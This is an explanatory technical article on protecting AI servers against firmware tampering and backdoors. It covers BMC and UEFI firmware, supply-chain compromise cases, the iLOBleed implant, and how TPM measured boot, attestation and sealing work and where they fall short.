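# Trusted Platform Modules and source-code review as defences against firmware tampering and backdoors in AI server hardware

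## The firmware in an AI server and the ways it can be tampered with

Firmware is software stored on a device's chips that starts and controls the hardware beneath the operating system. A server built for artificial intelligence (AI) contains dozens of chips with firmware, and much of that code runs before the operating system loads. Firmware tampering is an unauthorised change to this code at any point from its writing to its use. An attacker who tampers with firmware can keep control of a machine even after the owner reinstalls the operating system, and most security software does not detect the tampering because it runs in layers above the firmware.

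Governments and companies that buy such servers rely on three defences. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in the server, records the code the machine started and signs reports of that record. Audits compare the parts and firmware of a delivered machine with what the manufacturer shipped. In source-code review, specialists read the human-written code from which a supplier builds its firmware.

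### Sovereign data centres and imported firmware

These defences matter most to a sovereign AI data centre, which is a facility for training or running AI that a state, or an operator under its law, means to keep under national control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers, and nearly every real project falls well between the two. In Stuttgart, for example, the publicly funded HammerHAI centre is building on a system from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) with chips from NVIDIA, both American companies. The director of Stuttgart's computing centre said in an interview that the centre could not tell users to come back in ten years when a sovereign processor exists (Faye, 2026, *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in*).

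A state that owns the building controls the staff, the premises and the data on the drives, but it has less control over the firmware. Suppliers normally deliver firmware as compiled binaries, which people can read only with great effort, and many of the chips accept an update only if the supplier has signed it. An owner who finds a flaw therefore usually has to wait for the supplier to fix it, while the supplier, or anyone who coerces or steals from it, can produce new firmware that the machines will accept. The state still depends on the supplier after delivery, and each firmware release brings more foreign code into the building. NVIDIA, for example, published version 26.07.1 of the firmware for one of its AI servers in July 2026 and version 26.08.1 a month later.

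Writers on sovereignty have begun to define it in terms of control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) equates it with operational control, the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on them within local policy. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that judging by where the data sits can overstate a country's control, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which is about military computing, comes closest to the firmware problem. It argues that a government may believe its system is sovereign while critical actions still depend on a vendor's keys.

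### From power-on to a running job

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a typical AI server. It holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes a motherboard tray with the main processors and a GPU tray with the GPUs and the NVSwitch chips that link them.

When an operator plugs the server in, the baseboard management controller (BMC) is the first major component to start. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board, with its own processor, memory and network connection. Operators use it to control the machine remotely, even when the rest is off. On the DGX B200, one separate chip guards the BMC's firmware and another guards the main processor's. NVIDIA calls these chips ERoTs, for external root of trust. A root of trust is a component that everyone has to assume works correctly, because nothing beneath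 it checks it.

The operator then sends the command to switch the server on. Small logic chips bring up the voltages in the right order, and the main processor begins to run the UEFI firmware, which many people still call the BIOS. This firmware sets up the memory and looks for devices on PCIe, the fast links that connect the processor to the GPUs, network cards and drives. Meanwhile, each of those devices starts its own firmware. The UEFI firmware then fetches from one of the drives a boot loader, the short program that loads the operating system. If secure boot is on, the UEFI firmware runs only startup code that has an accepted digital signature.

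Several more layers of software follow before any AI runs. Cisco's getting-started guide for a comparable server lists the operating system and its kernel, the GPU driver, a Fabric Manager that configures the links between GPUs, the CUDA toolkit that programs use to run on the GPUs, and a library for communication among them. A job can then copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, into GPU memory and start calculating. Most of the firmware keeps running throughout the job.

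The full list of firmware is longer than this section suggests. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* gives firmware versions for network cards, drives, power supplies and even the TPM, and names eight outside makers based in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. For the newer DGX B300, the list in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* includes firmware for BlueField-3 and ConnectX-8, two lines of NVIDIA networking hardware.

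| Part | Who typically writes its firmware | What the part controls |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor (UEFI firmware) | The server maker, often on a base from a specialist such as American Megatrends (AMI) | The first steps of startup, the secure boot settings and the choice of operating system |
| BMC | The server maker, often on AMI's base | Power, boot settings, firmware updates, and a remote screen and keyboard |
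| GPUs and NVSwitch chips | NVIDIA | The calculation, the memory that holds the model, and traffic between GPUs |
| Network cards | The card maker, such as Intel or NVIDIA | Data entering and leaving; direct access to main memory, within limits that the operating system can set |
| Drives | The drive maker, such as Samsung, Micron or Kioxia | The data that comes back when the server reads a file, including the boot loader and stored models |
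| PCIe switches and retimers (signal repeaters) | Broadcom, Astera Labs | Traffic between the main processor and other parts |
| Power supplies | Delta, LiteOn | The electricity on which everything else depends |

Of these parts, the BMC probably has the widest reach. An operator can use its remote screen and keyboard to change BIOS settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The BMC also provides access to the GPUs. In NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, the command that updates the firmware of the whole GPU tray goes to the BMC's network address. An intruder who controls the BMC can do everything an administrator can do through it, except what signature checks on other chips block. The security firm Eclypsium has warned that a backdoor in a DGX server's BMC could control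 all the software on the server, including language models and their training data.

Such an intruder could steal a model or change it. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes an October 2026 report in which Eclypsium argues that slightly changing a coding model while it runs could push it towards choosing unsafe software components or weakening the checks on security certificates. Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. But a model's weights are numbers in memory, and small changes to them can have large effects. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) recounts how University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. The experiment is better evidence that tampering can wreck a model than that it can introduce a subtle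 bias, which is much harder.

### Hashes, signatures and signing keys

Most firmware protection relies on hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit hash. It always gives the same result for the same file, but changing one bit of a firmware image changes about half the bits of its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, and trial and error would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold identical firmware by comparing their 64-character hashes. To confirm that the firmware is good, they also need a hash from someone who knows what the good firmware looks like.

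A digital signature ties a file's hash to whoever approved the file. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. To sign firmware *m*, the supplier computes the hash H(*m*) and uses the private key to turn it into a signature *s*. A server with the public key computes H(*m*) itself and checks it against *s*. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* from that hash. One signature can cover many files. For example, NVIDIA signs AI models by listing the hash of every file in a manifest and signing the bundle, so altering any file makes the check fail. A valid signature on firmware shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this code, but not that the code is harmless or that the holder was the rightful one.

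Suppliers sign firmware with private keys, called signing keys, and whoever controls those keys controls what a machine will run. The server stores the matching public keys, or hashes of them, sometimes in fuses that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Keys can also authorise other keys. In secure boot, the top-level Platform Key authorises key exchange keys, whose holders can change the lists of startup code that the machine accepts or rejects. NVIDIA's July 2026 release for the DGX B200 added a 2023 Microsoft key exchange key to the secure boot settings, and NVIDIA signed the addition with its own Platform Key. Unless an operator can enrol its own keys and does so, these two American companies decide which boot loaders may start on that server, whatever country it is in.

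### Backdoors, vulnerabilities and eight cases of compromise

A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone added on purpose, whereas a vulnerability is a mistake that leaves an opening. In October 2026, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported one such mistake, a buffer overflow in server UEFI firmware. A buffer overflow happens when a program copies more data into an area of memory than it can hold and overwrites the memory beyond it, which can let an attacker run code.

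A backdoor differs from an accidental vulnerability in intention, which is hard to judge from code. Someone who wanted a deniable backdoor could write a bug that looks like a mistake. Conversely, NVIDIA's researchers found an undocumented interface for reading and writing memory in AMI's BMC firmware, which resembles a backdoor but which they reported as a vulnerability. An attacker can use either, but a mistake calls for a patch, while a backdoor also gives the buyer reason to question everything else from the same supplier.

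A server can be compromised at many points in its life. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists supply-chain threats that include compromised design and manufacture, intercepted deliveries and unintentional programming errors. The eight cases below cover these threats for firmware and the hardware that runs it.

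1. A backdoor written into the source. A developer at the supplier, or an intruder with a developer's access, adds it to the human-readable code. The supplier compiles, signs and ships it with the rest of the product.
2. A backdoor added during the build. The source stays clean, but a compromised compiler or build server inserts the backdoor while turning source into binary. The supplier then signs the result, quite possibly in good faith.
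3. Malicious firmware signed with a stolen key. The attacker need not touch the supplier's code at all. With the supplier's private key, the attacker's own firmware passes the same signature check as the genuine product.
4. Firmware replaced in transit. Somewhere between the factory and the data centre, in a warehouse or at a border, someone gets hold of the machine and writes different firmware to its chips.
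5. A chip added to the board. An extra component, absent from the design, taps or alters the signals between the legitimate ones. Press reports of such implants on Supermicro server boards remain disputed.
6. Altered silicon. The attacker changes the circuits inside a legitimate chip during its design or fabrication. The package looks the same from outside, and the firmware in it may be entirely genuine.
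7. A counterfeit or substituted component. Someone supplies a different part from the one that the manufacturer specified, often for profit, though a fake part can also carry malicious code. Counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels, as Osborne notes.
8. A vulnerability exploited after installation. The machine arrives exactly as its maker intended, and an attacker later uses a mistake in its genuine firmware to get in. The openings are plentiful: according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new BMC flaws in August 2026 and found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet.

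The cases can overlap. Diamond and colleagues illustrate the trade in counterfeits with an invented company that hurriedly buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. The new servers run 25% slower than the old ones, and two weeks of load tests don't explain why. The company's security staff then notice the servers contacting addresses in foreign countries where it does no business. The reseller eventually finds counterfeit parts in the servers and in its own warehouse, and an outside laboratory finds malware in them as well. Poor performance and odd network traffic alert the company, but a better-made counterfeit that made no suspicious connections would have shown neither sign.

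### The iLOBleed implant

Something similar happened in real servers when attackers planted malicious code, called an implant, in the firmware of HPE's BMC, which the company sells as Integrated Lights-Out (iLO). Amnpardaz, a security firm in Tehran, found the implant, now known as iLOBleed, while investigating attacks on Iranian organisations from 2020 onwards and published its findings in December 2021. In a passage quoted by Security Affairs, the firm wrote that it knew of no earlier report of real-world malware in iLO firmware.

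The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that the attackers disguised their code as a module of the iLO firmware. They used this implant to erase the server's disks and set it to repeat the erasure at intervals, so an administrator who rebuilt the system would lose it again. The implant also blocked iLO firmware updates, which should have removed it, while displaying a fake upgrade process and then the new version number.

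The login page exposed the deception, because HPE had redesigned it between iLO versions and the attackers had not copied the new design. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces evidence of an infected controller that gave its version as 2.55 but showed the login page of version 2.30. An administrator who checked only the version number would have found nothing wrong, because the infected firmware supplied that number.

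Nobody has established how the attackers first got in. According to two theories mentioned in The Record, they either exploited flaws in old iLO firmware or broke into the server's operating system and moved from there to the controller. Either would make iLOBleed an instance of case 8. HPE's advisory (2022) also supports this classification, since it traces the problem to a vulnerability that the company had disclosed and patched in 2017. However, patches for management controllers often go uninstalled. Eclypsium counted 7,799 iLO controllers reachable from the internet. Of these, 5,126 were iLO 4, the generation in which Amnpardaz found the implant, but the count does not show how many lacked the fix.

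HPE lists the newer iLO 5 as unaffected. Eclypsium argues that iLO 5, despite its hardware root of trust, is also at risk where an attacker can downgrade it to older, vulnerable firmware. These positions can be reconciled, since HPE is describing the known malware and Eclypsium is describing a way someone might install something like it.

Amnpardaz considered using such an expensive tool to wipe disks a blatant mistake, because destruction makes discovery more likely. Attackers who had copied data instead of wiping disks, and had also updated the login page, might still be undetected.

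## How a TPM records and reports what a server started

A TPM supports a check that does not rely on a component's description of itself. Such a description can be false, like the version number that the iLOBleed implant displayed. Code that is already running computes a hash of the next component and sends it to the TPM before that component starts. Engineers call this procedure measured boot and each hash a measurement. Measured boot covers the code that the main processor runs, but BMCs, GPUs and other parts with their own processors need separate checks.

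### Measured boot from reset to operating system

UEFI firmware generally follows the *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that defines the TPM. Its central rule is that running code must measure the next piece of code before handing control to it. On a typical server, the sequence is as follows.

1. The processor comes out of reset and runs a small piece of startup code that only the manufacturer can change. This is the root of trust for measurement. On servers that use Intel's Boot Guard, a module from Intel can do this job and measure the first block of the server maker's firmware.
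2. The first code hashes the main UEFI firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and starts that firmware.
3. The UEFI firmware measures its own settings, the secure boot keys and any drivers that add-in cards supply for the main processor to run.
4. It records a separator, a fixed value that marks the end of its preparations. It then measures the boot loader and starts it.
5. The boot loader measures the operating system's kernel and startup options, then starts the kernel. Linux can go on measuring files after that.

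A TPM is usually slow, so the specification recommends that the main processor do most of the hashing and send only the result.

Measured boot records the code that a server starts, but it does not stop malicious code from running. The TPM receives a malicious boot loader's hash before the boot loader runs, and the boot loader cannot remove the hash. If a measurement fails, the specification requires the firmware to put an error value into the registers for the startup record, because malicious code that started later could otherwise fill the empty registers with the hashes of clean firmware.

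### Platform Configuration Registers and the extend rule

The TPM keeps the record in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), of which a typical TPM has 24. Software cannot write a chosen value into the PCRs that record startup. It can only "extend" them, which means that the TPM combines the old value with a new measurement:

PCR<sub>new</sub> = H(PCR<sub>old</sub> || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The registers for the startup record normally begin at zero and return to their starting values only when the whole server resets. Because each new value depends on the previous one, a single 32-byte register can summarise any number of measurements.

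Small numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a toy TPM replaces the hash with this rule:

new = (7 × old + measurement) mod 101

"Mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The register starts at 0, and the server measures three components whose hashes are 12, 30 and 45.

| Startup sequence | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 30, 45 (the expected code) | 12 | 13 | 35 |
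| 12, 31, 45 (second component altered) | 12 | 14 | 42 |
| 30, 12, 45 (first two swapped) | 30 | 20 | 84 |

The final value changes if a component is altered or if the same components start in a different order. Firmware makers therefore have to keep the order constant between boots, or an unchanged server would produce different values.

The toy rule would not protect a real server, because anyone can run it backwards. An attacker whose altered component has left the register at 42 can work out which extra measurement would restore 35. Seven times 42 leaves a remainder of 92, and adding 44 gives 136, which leaves 35. The attacker can therefore hide the change by extending the register with 44. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement with SHA-256.

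The specification assigns different subjects to different registers:

| PCR | What it records |
|---|---|
| 0 | The server maker's UEFI firmware code |
| 1 | Settings for that firmware, such as the boot order |
| 2 | Drivers and other startup code from third parties, including those supplied by add-in cards |
| 3 | Settings for the third-party code |
| 4 | The boot loader and attempts to boot |
| 5 | Boot loader settings and the disk's partition table |
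| 6 | Whatever the server maker chooses |
| 7 | The secure boot keys and whether secure boot is on |
| 8–15 | The operating system's own measurements |

In *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation*, Intel engineers Yao and Zimmer (2020) give a rule of thumb that, of the first six registers, the even-numbered ones hold code and the odd-numbered ones hold settings. They also say firmware must leave out clock times, fan speeds and boot counts, which change constantly and would make every boot look different. Firmware must leave out serial numbers too, so two identical servers with the same firmware and settings should produce the same values in these registers. An operator can then use one set of expected values for a whole batch of machines, but has to identify each machine in some other way.

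### Attestation, message by message

In attestation, the server sends signed evidence about its startup to another machine, the verifier, which decides whether to trust the server. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) summarises an internet standard in which two other parties supply what the verifier needs. An endorser, usually the TPM's manufacturer, vouches that the signing key belongs to a real TPM. A reference-value provider, often the firmware's supplier, provides the hashes of known good firmware.

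1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheating in Linux games, uses 32 random bytes and deletes them after the check.
2. The server passes the nonce to its TPM and asks for a quote. The TPM signs the current PCR values together with the nonce.
3. The server sends the quote to the verifier, along with the event log. The log lists every measurement in order, with the register it went into and a description of what the server measured.
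4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the quote contains the nonce it has just sent.
5. The verifier replays the log. It starts with the registers' initial values, applies the extend rule to each entry and compares the results with the PCR values in the quote.
6. The verifier compares the individual entries with its reference values.
7. The verifier accepts or rejects the server, according to a policy that the operator has set.

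Suppose malware on the altered toy server tries to make the server pass as clean. The TPM will not sign 35, because the register holds 42. If the malware sends the true log of 12, 31 and 45, the replay gives 42 and matches the quote, but 31 is not a reference value. If it sends the clean log of 12, 30 and 45, the replay gives 35, which does not match the quote. It could also send an old quote for 35, saved before the alteration, but that quote contains the wrong nonce.

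Software can omit one of these checks by mistake. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap* reports such an omission in the TPM code of Project Veraison, an open-source project for building verifiers. A verifier that does not compare the nonce may accept an old quote with a valid signature.

The event log is kept in the server's ordinary memory because the TPM has too little room for it, so malware can edit it. The Trusted Computing Group explains that a verifier can check the log against the PCR values in the quote, and can use the log to interpret those values, which are hard to interpret on their own. The log also reduces the number of reference values a verifier needs when there are many acceptable versions. If three cards each have one driver measured into PCR 2, and each driver has four approved versions, the register has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 acceptable final values, but a verifier that reads the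 log needs only the 12 driver hashes.

Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, checked how faithfully real systems keep this log by placing a recorder between virtual machines and a software TPM. They started Linux 1,000 times with each of versions 245 to 258 of systemd, a widely used package of startup software. The main log agreed with what the TPM had received, but some optional Linux measurements went into separate files that a verifier must also request.

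The pattern of mismatches can help an operator find the cause. In Yao and Zimmer's examples, a mismatch in PCR 1 while PCRs 0 and 7 match means someone has changed the firmware settings. If PCR 0 differs and PCR 7 matches, the server has started different firmware under the same secure boot policy. The operator cannot tell from the hash alone whether the change was an official update or tampering.

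### The keys that identify a TPM

A program that imitated a TPM could sign any PCR values, so the verifier needs proof that the signing key is inside a real TPM. This proof starts with the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public half of this key belongs to one of its genuine TPMs. The private half stays inside the TPM.

The TPM cannot sign quotes with the endorsement key, as Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues (2026), in *Peacock*, point out. It creates a separate attestation key for that purpose. The verifier then has to establish that the two keys belong to the same TPM, which it does with an encrypted challenge:

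1. The server sends the endorsement key's certificate and the public half of the attestation key.
2. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's root certificate, which it must already hold and trust.
3. The verifier chooses a random secret and encrypts it with the public endorsement key, in a form that also names the attestation key.
4. The TPM decrypts the message and releases the secret only if it holds the attestation key that the message names.
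5. The server returns the secret. The verifier now knows that the attestation key is in a TPM that the manufacturer certified, and can store its public half for checking later quotes.

An attacker could copy the certificate, which is public, but could not complete step 4 without the private endorsement key.

The certificate identifies a TPM, but not the server around it. The link between a discrete TPM and its motherboard is solder. PCR values do not include serial numbers, so to know which machine has responded, an operator needs a record of which endorsement key belongs to which server. The operator also has to trust the TPM's manufacturer, because anyone who could misuse the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could certify a fake TPM.

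These keys have traditionally used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could work out a private attestation key and forge quotes. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (March 2026) announced replacement algorithms, with ML-KEM, an encryption method, for endorsement keys and ML-DSA, a signature method, for attestation keys. The group expects the industry to take some time to migrate fully, so a buyer whose servers will run for many years has reason to ask which algorithms their TPMs support.

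### Secure boot blocks, measured boot records

Secure boot checks code on the server before allowing it to run, but on its own it keeps no signed record for outsiders to inspect. Measured boot lets all code run, and a verifier checks the evidence afterwards. If a server uses only measured boot, malicious code can run until the verifier has checked the evidence and someone acts on it.

Secure boot is also less precise than measured boot. It accepts any validly signed code that is not on its list of forbidden code, including old versions with known flaws. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues describe how the BlackLotus malware exploited this by supplying a vulnerable boot loader that still had a valid signature. Measured boot records exactly which boot loader started, so a verifier that accepted only the current version should have found an unexpected hash in the entries for PCR 4.

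Comparing hashes can also detect malicious firmware signed with a stolen key (case 3), because its hash differs from that of the genuine release. This works only if the thief cannot also add the malicious hash to the verifier's reference values. When a supplier unknowingly ships a backdoor in an official release, the reference values normally match the backdoored version, so the comparison does not detect it.

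Most operators have good reason to use secure boot and measured boot together. PCR 7 links the two by recording the secure boot keys and whether the server enforces secure boot. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains that Azure data centres check these entries to confirm that secure boot is on and that only trusted parties can change the accepted keys. They also check that debugging is off, since a debugger can give access to a machine's memory.

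### Sealing a disk key to PCR values

A TPM can also act on its PCR values without a verifier. In sealing, it encrypts a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and attaches a condition that certain PCRs must hold certain values. When the server's software requests the key at startup, the TPM releases it only if the current PCR values meet that condition. In the toy example, a TPM with a key sealed to 35 would not release it to the altered server, whose register holds 42.

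Sealing lets a server restart without anyone typing a password, which matters in a building with thousands of machines. It can also protect data if a thief takes only the drives, because the key stays with the TPM. But the TPM either releases the key or withholds it, without using the event log. The Trusted Computing Group says this is why there are so many registers. Attestation alone would need only a few, but separate registers let the owner of a secret choose which kinds of change should block its release.

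A key sealed to PCR 0 becomes unavailable after any change to the server maker's firmware, including an official update, unless the operator prepares for the new value. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption commonly uses PCRs 7 and 11 instead, according to *Not Discrete Enough* (2026). PCR 7 depends on the secure boot settings, so most firmware updates don't change it. However, the TPM would still release a key sealed to PCRs 7 and 11 after firmware tampering that changed only PCR 0.

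BitLocker uses PCR 11 differently, to stop software that runs after the disk is unlocked from getting the disk key from the TPM. The TPM releases the key only while PCR 11 is zero, and Windows extends PCR 11 once it has unlocked the disk.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. Its maker certifies its endorsement key and can be a different company from the main processor's maker, in which case the processor's maker does not also control the signing of the evidence. However, measurements and unsealed keys travel over a connection on the board, which an attacker with physical access can tap or manipulate.

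A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected area of the main processor. It needs no extra chip and has no exposed connection of that kind, but the buyer has to trust the processor's maker for both the computing and the reporting. Lacko and Švenda distinguish it from an integrated TPM such as Microsoft's Pluton, whose connection lies inside the processor's package. Neither discrete nor firmware TPMs are safe in every setting, since researchers with physical access have attacked both.

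A virtual TPM is software that a cloud provider runs for a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Several virtual machines cannot safely share one physical TPM, so each gets its own virtual one. Google Cloud uses virtual TPMs for its Shielded VMs, including those with GPUs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of protected virtual machines in public clouds, concludes that virtual TPMs generally offer weaker guarantees than physical ones and have more places to attack.

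*Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that the cloud provider also certifies the virtual TPM's endorsement key, whereas a manufacturer certifies a physical TPM's key. A quote from a virtual TPM normally describes how the virtual machine started. It does not show which UEFI firmware the underlying physical server is running. A government that rents virtual machines therefore learns less about the hardware from a quote than one that owns the servers and checks their physical TPMs.

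### Running a verifier over a fleet

A verifier for a handful of machines can be quite simple. The server in *TPM-Attest* stores little more than the machines' public attestation keys, the manufacturers' certificates, the nonces in use and the expected PCR values. After a successful check, it issues a token that soon expires, so the machine has to attest again. Large operators add systems that keep the expected values up to date for every machine and withhold work from machines that fail the check.

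Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes the company's system as of May 2024. Google's machines contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card, and the verifier queries each of them. For every machine, Google generates a signed policy that lists these roots of trust, their identities, their expected firmware versions and the expected measurements. The job scheduler checks the machine against the policy just before giving it work. Only a machine that passes receives user data and the short-lived credentials a job needs.

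The policy is stored on the machine it describes, but its signature prevents the machine from altering it. The verifier keeps local copies of Google's public keys and the list of revoked policies, so it can complete the check even when a central database is unavailable. The verifier does not need to trust the BMC, which carries the requests and signed answers, because a compromised BMC could block these messages but not forge them.

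Google and Microsoft respond differently to failures. Google sends the machine to an automated repair system that tries to reinstall its software, because most failures come from faulty software releases. If failures rise during a release, the system halts the release. In Azure, Microsoft cuts off communication with the failing host and investigates the cause before repairing the host. Google's procedure returns healthy machines to work sooner, but a quick reinstallation could destroy evidence of an attack, which Microsoft's procedure is better at preserving.

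False alarms can make real tampering harder to find. If an update reaches 10,000 servers and 1% fail attestation for innocent reasons, staff have 100 failures to examine, and a single case of tampering would look much like the others. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that the problem is especially costly for AI clusters, which may need nearly every component in order to work at all. A wrong result could lead operators to reject equipment worth millions. They might therefore be tempted to ignore failures, but the group warns that attestation has no effect on security if nobody acts on the results.

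### Reference values after a firmware update

An official firmware update changes PCR 0 just as tampering does. In the toy example, 31 could be the hash of the supplier's new release, and 42 would then be the correct final value. Only the list of reference values distinguishes the update from an attack, so that list must change with every firmware release.

The supplier can provide the new values in a reference integrity manifest, a signed file that lists the measurements a verifier should expect. The operator checks the manifest's signature, tries the update on a few machines and confirms that their event logs match the manifest. It then approves the new values and installs the firmware on the rest of the fleet. During the rollout the verifier may have to accept both versions. Afterwards the operator needs to withdraw the old values, or an attacker could reinstall an older release with known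 flaws and still pass attestation. An operator could also derive the values from source code it has reviewed, but this requires a way to match that source to the supplier's binary.

Google shortens the overlap by setting expectations for each machine separately. When the intended firmware for a machine changes, Google Cloud generates a new policy and revokes the old one by its serial number. It does the same after a repair that replaces parts, so that an approved new network card is not mistaken for one an intruder installed.

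Google also replaces the credentials that each machine uses to identify itself to the others. Titan, a Google-designed chip that does much the same job as a TPM, seals these credentials. According to Google Cloud, the management system starts an update by announcing the intended versions. Titan then creates a key that works only if the machine starts those versions, and the credential system checks that condition before it encrypts new credentials with the key. Google revokes the old credentials. A machine that starts the wrong firmware cannot decrypt the new ones and drops out of the fleet, even if no verifier has checked it.

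Titan applies a similar rule to its own firmware. Version *X* can obtain keys for version *X* and earlier versions, but not for *X* + 1. After fixing a serious flaw in Titan, Google ties new credentials to the higher version number, so a chip still running the flawed version cannot open them.

Operating system updates can invalidate the expected values in less obvious ways. Lacko and Švenda found that version 251 of systemd's boot loader moved a measurement from PCR 8 to PCR 12. A verifier that still checked PCR 8 for it would have rejected healthy machines, and a disk key sealed to the old value of PCR 8 would have stayed locked.

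## What a correct TPM report leaves unproved

In the toy example, the verifier caught the altered component because honest code had measured it, a sound TPM had stored the result, and the verifier knew the right hash. If any of these conditions fails, a server can return a correctly signed quote while running malicious code. Even an accurate quote covers only what the server measured at startup, and it identifies the TPM but not the machine's location.

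### The first measuring code

On an ordinary server, no separate component measures the code that takes the first measurements. That code hashes the UEFI firmware, often including itself, and sends the results to the TPM, which cannot check whether they are accurate. If an attacker alters the code so that it always sends the hashes of genuine firmware, the event log still replays correctly and every value matches its reference.

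In *BIOS Chronomancy*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, changed 51 bytes of the code that takes a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop's first measurements. The laptop then sent its TPM the measurements of a clean BIOS, although the BIOS was not clean. A second piece of test malware survived attempts to overwrite the infected firmware with a clean copy. The laptop's measuring code was in firmware that software could rewrite, as was all the other such code the researchers had seen.

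One repair replaces the BIOS's measurement code with code that computes a checksum over itself while the TPM's clock records how long the calculation takes. Malware that forges the checksum has to do extra work, so the result arrives late. The method detected two pieces of malware in a real manufacturer's BIOS, but it requires knowing the normal time for each model of machine.

Intel Boot Guard instead moves the first step into the processor. TianoCore's *Additional Control Flows*, from the open-source project behind much UEFI firmware, gives the order of events:

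1. After power-on, the processor's microcode, which is low-level code inside the chip, finds a module that Intel has written and signed. It checks the signature and runs the module from memory inside the processor.
2. The module reads a manifest that the server maker has signed. Fuses set at the factory hold a hash of the maker's public key, so an attacker cannot substitute another key.
3. The module uses the manifest to check the initial boot block, the first part of the server maker's firmware.
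4. The initial boot block starts and takes over the checking and measuring of the rest.

Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard* describes a verified mode, which stops an unauthorised boot block from running, and a measured mode, which records measurements in the TPM. coreboot's *Intel Trusted Execution Technology* describes a related Intel feature in which a signed module measures the initial boot block into PCR 0 before the processor reaches its traditional first instruction. An attacker who rewrites the server maker's firmware cannot forge this first measurement, because Intel's module makes it before any of that firmware runs. AMD's server processors have a comparable feature, Platform Secure Boot.

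The protection depends on how the manufacturer set the fuses. The two modes are separate settings, so a machine can enforce signatures without having Intel's module make the first measurement. An operator can check these settings on delivery. *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, reproduces the output of one such check, which lists Boot Guard as enabled, its fuse as valid and the value of PCR 0 as successfully reconstructed.

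Researchers have also found mistakes in how machines implement Boot Guard. *TOCTOU* (short for "time of check to time of use"), a conference talk, reported several errors in the handling of firmware and a way to change the firmware after its signature is checked but before it is used. The fix is to check a copy of the firmware and then use only that copy. *Intel® Boot Guard*, a set of rules for firmware developers, forbids firmware from returning to the boot block's code in the flash chip once main memory is working, and requires the signature check on every route into startup, including waking from sleep.

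Intel's module is itself software, and a bug in it could undermine everything that follows. Intel (2024) describes several protections, such as a second copy of each return address, which shows whether a buffer overflow has altered the first, but concedes that such hardening cannot guarantee the module is free of bugs. The module also supports LMS, a hash-based signature scheme. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, favour such schemes for startup checks because the hash functions they use are well studied and firmware signatures have to stay secure for many years. With Boot Guard, an operator still has to trust the first code that runs, but that code now comes from Intel, which also holds the key that signs it.

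### A backdoor in the official release

A server also passes attestation if its supplier has unknowingly shipped a backdoor in an official release, because the reference values come from that same release. Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues cite the ShadowHammer campaign, in which attackers distributed malicious code to customers through a supplier's compromised update system despite its cryptographic checks.

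Reference values can also be wrong because of how the operator obtained them. An operator without a manifest may record each new server's values when it first starts. If someone replaced the firmware during shipping, the operator records the tampered version as good, and the server will pass every later check. Comparing servers from the same batch would expose a single altered machine, since identical machines should produce identical values, but it would not help if the whole batch carried the same altered firmware.

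No change to the TPM can fix this, because it handles hashes and has no information about what the code does. Somebody has to examine the firmware itself and confirm that the same version is on the server. Attestation research often leaves this problem aside. *Proof of Cloud*, for example, trusts the processor makers' keys and microcode and assumes that nobody compromised the machine before it reached the data centre. Those assumptions are reasonable for a study of cloud computing, but they exclude much of what worries a state that buys servers from abroad.

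### Code that nothing measured

If firmware starts a component without measuring it, the quote and the event log still agree, because the component appears in neither. A verifier can confirm that a log is genuine much more easily than that it is complete.

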